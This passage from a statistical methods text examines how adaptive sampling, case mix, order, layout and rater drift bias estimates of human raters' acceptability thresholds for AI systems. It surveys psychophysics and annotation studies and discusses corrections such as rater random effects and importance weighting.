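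A developer who needs only the 10% point can avoid estimating the slope by aiming a staircase at that point, though this takes nearly twice as many judgments. A developer who needs the spread can run two staircases with different targets and calculate it from the distance between their estimates.

One can also keep every answer and correct the fit. Chaudhuri and Merfeld (2012), in *Signal detection theory and vestibular perception*, simulated tests of the sense of balance, in which people say whether they moved left or right. They ran 10,000 staircases that made the movement smaller after three correct answers and larger after one mistake. The fitted spread averaged 0.93 when the true value was 1, a milder bias than in the simple staircase. The bias was about 30% of the estimate's standard deviation with 50 trials, and was substantial with fewer than 200. Their corrected fit subtracts the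 main term of a standard formula for small-sample bias at each round of the calculation. This raised the average to 1.01 and increased the standard deviation only from 0.26 to 0.27.

Multiplying the fitted spread by a correction factor would also raise the average, but it would increase the scatter in proportion. The right factor also depends on the step size and the shape of the curve, so a factor that works for one staircase may fail for another. Chaudhuri and Merfeld's method avoids the extra scatter, although they could not say exactly why a general formula removes a bias caused by dependence between trials. They also left lapses out of their model, so a team that uses the method on acceptability judgments should first test it on simulated raters who sometimes click the wrong button.

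Stopping rules can add a separate bias. Kristensen and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that ends early because the drug seems to work very well, which exaggerates the estimate of its effect. Similarly, if a session ends as soon as the threshold estimate looks precise, the sessions that end early will tend to be those where the rater looked more consistent than they are. Fixing the number of questions in advance prevents this, but some of the questions will be unnecessary.

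### Pooling raters who saw different cases

Pooling raters' answers can produce the opposite error, a curve that is too flat. Suppose half the raters have a threshold of 5 and half a threshold of 7, all with a spread of 1, and each rater follows their own staircase. Each staircase settles around its rater's threshold, so the first group objects about half the time to cases near 5, and the second group objects about half the time to cases near 7. A researcher who pools the answers without recording who gave them sees an objection rate near 50% at both severities.

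The table shows what would happen with long staircases and a step of 1.

| Severity | Objection rate if everyone judged these cases | Objection rate in the pooled answers | Share of pooled answers from the stricter half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 16% | over 99% |
| 5 | 26% | 46% | 91% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 74% | 54% | 9% |
| 8 | 92% | 84% | under 1% |

The last column shows the cause. The objection rate at severity 5 should be an average over the whole group, but 91% of the answers there come from the stricter half, because the staircases of the more tolerant raters rarely go that low.

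A single curve fitted to the pooled answers has a spread of about 2.6, compared with about 1.4 for the group's true curve. The fitted curve puts the 10% point at severity 2.6 instead of 4.15. At severity 2.6, fewer than one answer in a hundred would be an objection, so a system with that boundary would refuse a great deal that almost everyone accepts. Slope bias pushes the boundary the other way, so in a study with both problems the two errors might cancel by chance. But slope bias shrinks as fixed-step staircases get longer, while the pooling error remains however many answers the researcher collects.

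The remedy is to record who gave each answer and allow for differences between raters in the model. In the notation of this example, rater i's response curve becomes

P(objection by rater i at x) = Φ((x − a − uᵢ)/s)

where uᵢ is the distance of that rater's threshold from the average, a. Statisticians call uᵢ a random effect and usually assume that it follows a bell curve across raters.

Kristensen and colleagues show why this works with adaptive data. The likelihood of one rater's answers is a product over trials, and each trial contributes two factors:

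P(answer | severity, threshold, spread) × P(severity | earlier severities and answers)

The second factor comes from the staircase's rule. Once the earlier answers are known, the rule determines the next severity, whatever the rater's true threshold. The factor is therefore the same for every threshold and spread the computer tries, so it doesn't affect the fit. With rater effects, the calculation averages the first factors over the possible values of uᵢ, and the second factors still drop out. The formula to maximize is thus the same as for cases chosen in advance, and with enough data the estimates approach the truth in the same way.

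This argument requires that each answer stay linked to its rater, which naive pooling does not do, and that the choice of case depend only on what the researcher has recorded. An assistant would break the second condition by starting some raters at milder cases after an unrecorded conversation suggested they were strict, because the choice would then carry information about uᵢ that the model lacks.

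The argument applies to large samples, so slope estimates can still be biased in small ones. Kristensen and colleagues simulated 25, 50 or 100 participants with 25 to 100 trials each, and compared a staircase with cases drawn evenly from the scale. The staircase gave more biased slopes, although the gap was smaller when participants differed and the model allowed for those differences. With at least 50 participants and 100 trials each, the bias was small. The staircase's slopes also had larger total errors, which combine bias and scatter. For the midpoint, the staircase did better when participants were alike and about equally well when they differed. The exact sizes of these effects may not apply to other studies, because the midpoint of the simulated curve lay just below the lowest level tested.

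Fitting a separate curve to each rater and averaging the results doesn't remove the bias caused by short staircases, because all the estimates of spread share it. With 1,000 raters and 30 trials each, the average spread would be very precise but still too small.

A model with rater effects has drawbacks too, because it requires several answers from each person and assumes a bell curve, which would be wrong for a group as divided as the one in the example. A developer who wants only the curve for the whole population can instead run one staircase and take each answer from a new, randomly chosen rater, much as some drug-dose trials test each patient once. Raters' own views then don't affect which case they see, so pooling the answers does no harm. But one answer per rater isn't enough to separate a rater's wavering from disagreement between raters, a problem covered in a later section.

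### When the assumed curve is wrong

Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, examined what happens when a method such as QUEST or ZEST uses the wrong spread. They tested the depth perception of 260 people and found spreads from 0.03 to 3.5 on their scale, too wide a range for any single value to suit everyone.

In simulated sessions of 30 trials, assuming too small a spread biased the threshold more than assuming too large a one, although a much too large value also did harm. This is in line with Treutwein's advice to err on the large side. Earlier yes-or-no simulations reviewed in the same paper showed the same asymmetry. The paper recommends first measuring the spreads of a sample of people, then assuming a value between the 60th and 80th percentiles. For acceptability, this advice also errs on the side of caution. If the developer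 assumes a spread of 1.5 for the example rater and finds the midpoint correctly, the calculated 10% point is 4.08, where the rater objects only 2.7% of the time.

Chopin and colleagues probably agree with Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues, although they say it is safer to overestimate the slope, which sounds like the opposite advice. The average "slope" of 1 that Chopin and colleagues cite appears to be Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues' average spread.

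Studies differ on whether to fix the spread. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues found that ZEST with a well-chosen fixed spread generally outperformed five methods that allowed the spread to vary, including versions of psi and psi-marginal. But psi-marginal outperformed ZEST in Chopin and colleagues' simulations. The simulated observers were different, so neither result establishes which approach is better for judgments of acceptability. Estimating the spread takes more trials, but fixing it requires a preliminary study.

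A wrong spread is a mild case of a wrong model, which can make adaptive sampling less accurate than random sampling. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that, like psi, choose the case expected to teach the most. In 1,000 simulated experiments, the true relationship was a curve with one bend. When the model allowed for a bend, adaptive sampling learned faster than random sampling, and both reached the same accuracy. Adaptive sampling ended with worse predictions than random sampling when the model allowed only a straight line.

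A model that can represent the truth will converge to it on almost any informative set of cases. A model that can't, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, can only approximate the truth, and the best approximation depends on where the cases lie. Suppose a rater usually accepts questions about locks below a threshold of 6 and questions about proteins below a threshold of 4, but the model has a single threshold for both subjects. Nine in ten of the questions an assistant receives are about locks, so fitting the model to a random sample puts its threshold close to 6. If an adaptive rule instead draws half of the cases from each subject, the threshold settles near 5, and the assistant refuses lock questions between 5 and 6 that the rater usually accepts.

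In Sloman and colleagues' simulations, the bias was larger when the model was worse. They found the same pattern in a task closer to human judgment, where simulated people chose whether to accept one of 200 gambles. The model assumed expected utility theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability. Adaptive sampling worked well when the simulated people followed that theory. But when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive sampling predicted their choices less accurately than random sampling did. Although these results come from simulations, the parallel with acceptability is close, since nobody has a complete theory of how raters weigh the features of a request.

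Assuming more noise than the data contain reduced the bias. In the straight-line experiments, raising the assumed standard deviation tenfold almost eliminated the bias. Sloman and colleagues then reused the cases chosen under the lower noise level and got nearly the same improvement, so the benefit came from less confident predictions, not from a better choice of cases. However, the same number of answers then supports weaker conclusions.

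They also suggest mixing in exploratory trials. A study of acceptability could choose one case in five at random from the requests that the system will receive in use. Even if these cases provided no information about the threshold, the other 80 judgments out of 100, if well placed, would give a standard error of 0.14, compared with 0.125 for 100 well-placed judgments. The researcher could then check whether the fitted curve predicts the judgments on the random cases, which no adaptive rule selected. A curve that predicts the selected cases well and the random ones badly probably has the wrong form.

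### Error rates from borderline-heavy samples

Selected cases also give a misleading picture of how often a system makes mistakes. Suppose clear cases make up 90% of use and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, while borderline cases make up the other 10% and it gets 30% of them wrong. Its error rate in use is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

If half of the test cases are borderline, the measured error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%, about four times the rate in use, purely because the mix of cases is different. This can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A second classifier with error rates of 3% on clear cases and 20% on borderline ones would look better on this test, at 11.5%, but would make more mistakes in use, at 4.7%.

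Li and colleagues drew most of the requests in PluriHarms from the middle of the scale, so the average error on those requests is not an estimate of the average error on everyday requests.

Reweighting corrects the mix. Write p(x) for the share of use that consists of cases of type x, q(x) for their share of the sample, and L(x) for the error rate on them. The rate a developer wants is the sum of p(x)L(x) over all types, which can be rewritten as

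Σ p(x)L(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the sample, with each case weighted by p(x)/q(x). In the example, a clear case has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a borderline case a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With 100 cases of each kind, the expected number of errors is 1 for clear cases and 30 for borderline cases, so the corrected error rate is (1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30)/200 = 3.9%.

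Reweighting can make an estimate more precise or much less precise. The corrected rate from these 200 cases has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, while 200 cases drawn at random from use would give 1.4 points. Over-sampling borderline cases helped here because most of the uncertainty about errors is in those cases. But with 190 borderline cases and only 10 clear ones, the standard error would be 2.9 points, because one mistake on a clear case would move the result by nine points.

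The correction also requires knowing what share of real requests are borderline. If the share were 20% instead of 10%, the true error rate would be 6.8%. A developer can estimate this share by placing a random sample of real requests on the severity scale, without asking raters whether each one is acceptable.

### Recording how each case was chosen

Adaptive sampling seldom produces two groups with known shares. The chance of choosing a given case changes after every answer, and the pool of unjudged cases shrinks. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) introduces weights for this situation, in a method called LURE ("levelled unbiased risk estimator"). Active learning is the machine-learning term for using earlier labels to choose which examples to label next.

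Suppose the stock holds N cases and raters judge M of them. Let q_m be the probability with which the procedure chose the m-th case from those still unjudged, and L_m the error on it (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise). The estimated error rate over the whole stock is

R = (1/M) · Σ v_m L_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

When the procedure makes the m-th choice, N − m + 1 cases are left. If it chooses purely at random, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero, and the weight is 1. Cases more likely than average to be picked get weights below 1, and less likely cases get weights above 1. With 1,000 cases in stock and 100 judgments, a first case chosen with five times the average probability has a weight of 0.28, and one chosen with half the average probability has a weight of 1.90. If raters judge the entire stock, every weight is correctly 1.

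The weights remove the bias only if every unjudged case has some chance of selection. Staircases and rules that always take the highest-scoring case break this condition, because they give all other cases a probability of zero. The estimate then leaves out any errors among the cases that could not be chosen. One fix is to choose a case at random with a small probability, ε, and follow the rule otherwise.

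A small ε makes the estimate unstable. If ε is 10%, a first case chosen by the rule has a weight of about 0.1, while any other case, which only a random draw could have picked, has a weight of about 9.1. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the ten or so random cases out of 100. It is better to give each case a probability that increases with how promising it is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the probabilities were exactly proportional to the errors, the estimate would have no sampling error. Nobody can know the errors in advance, but a rule that approximates these probabilities well can make the corrected estimate more precise than the uncorrected one, as happened in one of their tests on images of handwritten digits.

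A team has to save the selection probabilities when it chooses the cases. If it adds cases by hand because they look interesting, nobody can calculate their weights afterwards. Researchers often ignore this bias. Of 15 much-cited papers on active learning with images that Farquhar and colleagues checked, only two mentioned it and none corrected it.

### Why correction can hurt training

Farquhar and colleagues found that using the same weights to train a model on the selected cases helped when they fitted straight lines, but not when they trained neural networks. The weighted fits came close to the line they would have got from labelling the whole stock. With a neural network of about 80,000 parameters, the weights removed the selection bias, but accuracy on new images stayed the same or became slightly worse.

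They explain this through overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples better than new ones. Overfitting makes the error on the training examples look too low, and selecting difficult examples makes it look too high. The two effects can partly cancel, so removing only one may make the result worse.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a kind of network that overfits less. If overfitting were the reason, the weights should have helped these networks. Across nine datasets, with every experiment repeated 40 times, the weights removed the bias in the measured error but barely affected the quality of the trained networks. Murray and colleagues hypothesize that the weights add variance, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the training, and that this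 cancels the benefit. Neither this hypothesis nor the overfitting explanation has decisive support.

The advice is clearer for testing a finished system. The system no longer changes in response to the test cases, so overfitting to them isn't a concern, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the weights have little downside and usually help. In training, a developer should compare weighted and unweighted versions on a random sample of real requests. A response curve with two or three parameters is more like the straight lines Farquhar and colleagues tested than their networks, so weighting may well help when the curve's shape is uncertain, though their experiments did not include response curves.

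### The Bayesian reply

Some Bayesian statisticians deny that selection needs any correction. Farquhar and colleagues recount that David MacKay took this view of active learning in 1992. He appealed to the likelihood principle, the principle that the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about an unknown quantity. The probability of choosing each case drops out of the likelihood, as the two factors above showed, so an answer should count the same whether a staircase or a coin toss selected the case.

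The two-trial example shows how this can be true even though slope bias appears in maximum-likelihood fits. Suppose raters' true objection rates at severity 5 are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The researcher asks a second question only after an objection, and starts with a Bayesian prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

| Answers | Share of raters | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Bayesian estimate (mean) | True average rate of these raters |
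|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 1/2 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Objects, then accepts | 1/6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Objects both times | 1/3 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The Bayesian estimates are right on average for each set of answers, even though the researcher asked again only after objections. The maximum-likelihood estimates average 42% across all the raters, whose true average is 50%. Both analyses used the correct likelihood, but its highest point alone is a poor summary of it when there are only one or two answers.

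The guarantee applies to a population of raters that matches the starting belief, but the estimate can still be biased for a particular person. For the example rater, whose true rate is 15.9%, the Bayesian estimate would average 37% over many repetitions, because two answers are too few to overcome the starting belief. If most raters were like this one, a starting belief that treats all rates as equally likely would be wrong, and so would the estimates based on it.

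The reply also assumes that the model is right. Sloman and colleagues used fully Bayesian methods and found that adaptive selection did no lasting harm when the model could represent the truth. When it could not, the same methods produced worse predictions from adaptive cases than from random ones. For judgments of acceptability, a correct model would need the right severity scale, the right shape of curve, and a way to account for lapses and differences between raters. The analysis must also include every answer that influenced the choice of cases. If the researcher discards the early trials of a staircase as practice, the severities of the later cases depend on answers that are missing from the likelihood.

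Even if the model is correct, the raw share of errors in a borderline-heavy sample need not equal the error rate in use. A Bayesian can estimate the error rate at each severity from the selected cases without weights, but must then average those rates over the cases the system meets in use. In the classifier example, this means multiplying 1% by 0.9 and 30% by 0.1 and adding the results. The shares 0.9 and 0.1 cannot be estimated from the raters' answers.

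## How the cases shown change the judgments

The corrections for adaptive sampling assume that a rater would answer a given case the same way whatever cases came before it. Experiments show a rater's threshold can move when the mix of cases changes. Adaptive methods change the mix on purpose, so they may move the threshold they are meant to find. Labelling projects show answers also vary with the order of the cases, the layout of the screen and the time spent on the task.

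### When violations become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which people sorted a long series of items into two classes while one class became rarer or more common. In the experiment closest to judging acceptability, participants acted as ethics reviewers and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. Other people's ratings had already placed each proposal between very ethical and very unethical. For one group, unethical proposals became rarer after the first 96. This group rejected ethically ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 decisions than in the first 48. A second group, which saw a constant mix, was just as likely to reject them at the end as at the start.

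In five of the other experiments, participants judged whether coloured dots were blue. In the first of these, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and participants began to call some purplish dots blue. They did the same when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer dots blue.

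Levari and colleagues also asked some participants to answer consistently. They gave others the same instruction and offered them $10 each if they were among the five most consistent. The coefficient measuring the shift was 22.0 without the instruction, 27.8 with it, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the prize. The prize seems to have weakened the shift without removing it. They tested warnings and payment only on dots, so these experiments don't show whether either would help people judge research proposals.

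Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the proposals task with 60 people aged 18 to 35 and 60 people aged 60 or over. In an example they call anecdotal, young adults' rejections of a proposal rated about 33% ethical rose from 33% to 50% when unethical proposals became rarer. Under the bell-curve model, this means their threshold fell by 0.44 spreads. The same shift would move the example rater's threshold from 6 to about 5.6, a change more than three times the standard error after 100 well-placed judgments.

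The older adults showed no significant shift on the proposals and a smaller one on the dots. They took 2.4 seconds longer to judge each proposal. Devine and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between cases, or more careful thought, might protect against the shift, but their experiment did not vary either.

### Why rare cases can also be missed

Research on searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans, usually finds the opposite, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers were much more reluctant to report a target when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials than when about half of trials had one. Their criterion for reporting a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their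 sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

Feedback helps explain why judgments shift in two directions. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that told observers after every trial whether they were right. Levari and colleagues gave no feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) report in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that when later researchers added feedback to the dot task, people called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rare.

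Their explanation depends on which errors people learn about. Suppose an observer misses 16% of targets and wrongly reports a target in 16% of other cases. If 50 of 100 cases are targets, the observer makes 8 errors of each kind. If only 6 are targets, the observer makes about 1 miss and 15 false alarms. The observer then learns from feedback that nearly all the errors are false alarms, and so reports fewer targets and misses a larger share of them.

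Without feedback, observers know only how often they have said "yes". After a long run of "no" answers, they may conclude that targets are rare, or suspect they are saying "no" too often and start saying "yes" to weaker cases.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) discusses range-frequency theory, which offers another explanation for the shift that occurs without feedback. In this theory, people judge a case partly by its position between the most extreme cases they have seen and partly by its rank among recent cases. If cases are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a case at severity 5 is halfway up the range and worse than half of the others. If cases above 5 then fall to 6% of the total, the case is still halfway up the range but is now worse than 94% of the others. With equal weight on the two measures, its apparent severity rises from 50% to 72%.

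The theory also predicts that more extreme examples would counteract the shift. If the range extended to 20, the same case would be a quarter of the way up, and its apparent severity would be about 60%. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which widening the range of the rare class reduced or eliminated the shift.

People do not always widen a category when examples of it become rare. Lyu and colleagues showed images of blood cells to 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Lyu and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that the widening reported by Levari and colleagues was most reliable when people had no feedback,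 did not know how common the targets were, and had no clear standard to apply. Most judgments of acceptability meet all three conditions, so raters will probably become stricter when violations become rare. Raters who apply a written policy and receive regular corrections may become more lenient instead.

Feedback is therefore a poor remedy. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, notes that real screening cannot provide feedback, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answers were known. In judgments of acceptability, feedback would also teach raters where the developer draws the line, when the aim is to learn where the raters draw it. The effects of feedback can also outlast the training. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, people who had completed a block with rare targets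 and feedback were more reluctant to report targets in the next block.

### Order, layout and neighbouring cases

People who label text also change their answers for reasons other than the mix of cases they see. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people to label tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five arrangements of the same two questions, and collected three sets of labels for the same 3,000 tweets under each arrangement.

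| Arrangement | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

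In the last two arrangements, people gave fewer positive labels for each question when they answered it on the second pass. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the second-pass labels less reliable.

The layout also affected classifiers trained on the labels. Four of the five classifiers agreed with one another about which tweets were offensive at 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The fifth, trained on the one-screen labels, agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. A developer who changes the layout between rounds of data collection could therefore mistake its effect for a change in people's views.

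Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed the same labels by each tweet's position in its batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language. The tweets were in random order, so a steady change in the mix cannot explain the decline unless the randomization was faulty, which Beck and colleagues could not rule out. Tiredness or boredom might explain it, but the design could not test this because everyone who labelled a given tweet saw it at the same position.

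Evidence about the effect of neighbouring cases is weaker. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had people rate texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator said afterwards that, after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so seen the next texts as more objective. The researchers did not test this.

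### Drift during long projects

Newer studies have followed labellers for longer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

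This pattern would arise if each student's standard drifted separately, but the gap in time may not be the cause. The students labelled the later batches over longer periods, which overlapped with university deadlines and tests. Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and took this as a sign that students were labelling without paying attention. But labels drawn at random in the dataset's overall proportions would give an average run of about 1.6, so the longer runs are weak evidence of inattention.

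Attention checks don't necessarily catch drift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined an older dataset of image labels and found nine people who had passed its checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Since the researchers picked these people for their decline, chance may account for part of it. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists seemed to become stricter, whereas the labellers in Beck and colleagues' study became more lenient. Researchers therefore can't assume that tiredness always moves answers in the same direction.

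### What a staircase may do to the threshold

A simple staircase shows a much narrower mix of cases. With a step of 1, once it has settled around the example rater's threshold of 6, about 92% of its cases have a severity of 5, 6 or 7, and only 4% have a severity of 8 or above. None of the experiments described above used a staircase, so its effect on judgments of acceptability is an inference.

The direction of the effect is not obvious, because a staircase removes clearly harmless cases as well as clear violations. A simple model helps here. Suppose the rater has a threshold of 6 when the cases average 5, and that the threshold moves by one fifth of any change in the average severity of recent cases. The fraction is invented, but the direction matches what Levari and colleagues found. If a staircase keeps its cases close to its target, it settles as follows:

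| Target objection rate | Average severity of the cases shown | Rater's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10% | 4.65 | 5.93 |
| 1% | 3.34 | 5.67 |

A staircase aimed at the midpoint makes this rater slightly more lenient, because its cases are worse on average than the original mix. A staircase aimed at 1% makes the rater stricter, because it shows almost only mild cases. Both staircases follow the threshold as it moves, which changes the mix again and makes the total shift a quarter larger than the initial one. A cautious developer who chooses a low target therefore risks building a system that refuses too much.

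The fitted curve may not show that a rater's threshold has drifted. If the threshold falls steadily from 6 to 5.56 while the researcher shows a balanced set of cases, the fitted threshold will be about 5.8 and the fitted spread about 1.01. The curve will fit well, and its standard error will not include the drift.

### Countermeasures

A researcher can keep the context steady by mixing clear cases into the session at a constant rate. For example, one case in four could come from a fixed set, half of it plainly harmless and half plainly terrible, while the staircase chooses the rest. The best evidence for this method is that the groups that saw a constant mix in Levari and colleagues' experiments showed almost no shift. Having 75 well-placed judgments instead of 100 raises the standard error of the threshold only modestly, from 0.125 to 0.145, and the clear cases also help to estimate the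 lapse rates. The number of clear cases needed is unknown, and they would not prevent tiredness.

Showing cases in random order prevents a case's position from being confused with its severity. Beck and colleagues recommend random order until researchers understand order effects better, and note that active learning often orders cases to suit the model. Each rater should get a separate random order, so the researcher can compare answers to the same case early and late in a session. The rater's standard may still drift, but the drift will affect all cases about equally. A staircase cannot use a fully random order, although the researcher can randomize when the clear cases appear.

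Another option is to interleave two staircases, one starting at severity 9 and the other at 3, choosing between them at random on each trial. This balances the cases shown early in the session and makes the next case harder to predict. If the two staircases settle at different levels, the starting point is probably still affecting at least one of them. But interleaving cannot detect a shift in the rater's standard, because the same rater judges both staircases in the same context, so both would move together. Both staircases also end up near the threshold, so the rater again stops seeing clear cases. To measure the effect of context, the researcher has to run the descending and ascending staircases separately, with different raters assigned to each at random.

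A researcher can detect a shift in raters' threshold for objecting by showing some borderline cases early and again late, without announcing the repeats, and counting the changes in each direction. Random wavering produces about as many changes from acceptance to objection as the reverse, while drift makes one direction more common. If the threshold falls from 6 to 5.56, a case at severity 6 changes from acceptance to objection 33.5% of the time and from objection to acceptance 16.5% of the time. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 130 repeated cases, which is too many for one session but manageable with 13 raters who each repeat ten. Raters may recognize a repeated case, so a reworded version of equal severity is safer. This method cannot distinguish the effect of the mix of cases from that of tiredness.

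A time term in the model can estimate a gradual change:

P(objection at x) = Φ((x − a − b·t)/s)

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end, a is the threshold at the start, and b is the total drift. Levari and colleagues similarly included trial number in their models and let its effect differ between participants. For one rater with 100 well-placed judgments, the standard error of b is about 0.43 spreads, so a drift of 0.44 could not be told apart from noise. Averaging over 16 raters reduces the standard error to 0.11. The formula assumes a steady drift, but a break could restore a tired rater's standard.

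Other terms can represent the recent cases and answers themselves. Devine and colleagues used a model by Robert Wilson in which past cases push the next answer in the opposite direction, while past answers make the same answer more likely. An ordinary staircase makes these influences hard to separate, because the last case and the last answer together determine the next severity. Inserting clear cases at random helps, because their severity does not depend on the last case or answer.

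### Which context should count

Keeping the mix of cases constant makes a threshold stable, but the researcher still has to choose the mix. The PluriHarms raters saw mostly requests near the middle of the scale, and they might have judged the same requests differently if they had appeared among everyday questions about recipes and spreadsheets.

One argument is that raters should see the same mix of cases that will arise when the system is used. If the aim is to avoid actions that users would object to, the relevant standard is the one users apply when they encounter those actions. Raters for an assistant whose actions are nearly all harmless should then see mostly harmless cases. Evidence from judgments made without feedback suggests that these raters will object to milder actions than they would if shown a balanced set.

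As the assistant improves, its users see fewer objectionable actions and may start to object to milder ones. An assistant that keeps learning from those objections becomes increasingly restrictive, even though the actions haven't changed. Levari and colleagues describe a similar problem for institutions that fail to recognize their own success because they judge each new case against a background that has improved.

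They also argue that some concepts should depend on context and others should not. A shopper can reasonably count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not treat jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Many questions of acceptability resemble the second example. The danger lock-picking instructions pose to a householder does not depend on what other requests a rater saw that morning. A fixed set of reference cases is therefore more suitable for a line drawn by a written policy than the changing mix of cases in use.

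Showing each rater only one case would remove the influence of other cases in the session, but not the influence of the rater's past experience. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had been targets of toxic content online had 1.48 times the odds of rating new content as toxic, while people who had witnessed it had 0.78 times the odds. Starting from a 50% chance of a toxic rating, these ratios correspond to 60% for targets and 44% for witnesses. The researchers suggest that witnesses compare new content with worse things they have seen.

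Every judgment depends on context, so a developer should report the mix of cases along with the threshold, and ideally measure the threshold under two mixes with separate groups of raters. If the threshold is 6.0 in a balanced set and 5.6 in the mix expected in use, collecting more answers will not remove the difference, and the developer has to decide which standard the system should follow.

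## Separating a rater's wavering from disagreement between raters

Raters will split over borderline cases even when they all see the same mix of cases. This may be because each rater is torn, or because each is sure but disagrees with the others. A developer needs to know which, because the remedies differ.

### Why one answer per rater is not enough

Suppose raters' thresholds follow a bell curve around an average a with standard deviation t, and each rater's own impressions fluctuate with spread s. A randomly chosen rater objects when a momentary impression of the case exceeds that rater's threshold. Both quantities vary independently, and independent variances add, so the group's response curve is

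P(objection at x) = Φ((x − a)/√(s² + t²))

If each rater gives only one answer, we can estimate only this curve. Suppose its spread is 1. Then s could be 1 and t zero, so that everyone has the same line and wavers around it. But s could also be 0.6 and t 0.8, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and then most of the variation is between people. Any two values whose squares add up to 1 fit the answers equally well, however many raters take part.

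If cases are misplaced, so that their true severities scatter around the labelled ones with standard deviation m, the group's spread becomes √(s² + t² + m²). In the earlier example, three cases labelled 7 really lay at 6, 7 and 8, so m was about 0.8 and a spread of 1 looked like 1.3.

Asking the same rater twice shows how much of the variation is wavering. Take a case at the group's midpoint. If all the variation is wavering, a rater's second answer matches the first 50% of the time, like two tosses of a coin. With s = 0.6 and t = 0.8, it matches 72% of the time, because most raters' thresholds lie some way from the midpoint and push both answers in the same direction. The general formula at the midpoint is

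P(same answer) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the share of the total variance that the two answers have in common and the arcsine is in radians. In this example, r is 0.64.

When a rater judges the same case twice, the two answers share the rater's threshold and any error in the case's position. Any other pair of answers shares at most one of these. The table compares two groups, each with a total spread of 1.

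| Source of the two answers | What they share | Match if s = 0.6, t = 0.8, m = 0 | Match if s = 0.6, t = 0.6, m = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same case twice | t² + m² | 72% | 72% |
| Same rater, two cases at the same labelled severity | t² | 72% | 62% |
| Two raters, same case | m² | 50% | 59% |
| Two raters, two cases at the same labelled severity | nothing | 50% | 50% |

Exact repeats measure wavering but give the same result for both groups. To find out whether the rest of the variation comes from the raters or from the scale, a researcher also has to compare one rater's answers to different cases at the same severity level, or different raters' answers to the same case. The model with rater effects described earlier makes the first comparison at all severities at once, so it can estimate t without repeats, but it cannot separate s from m.

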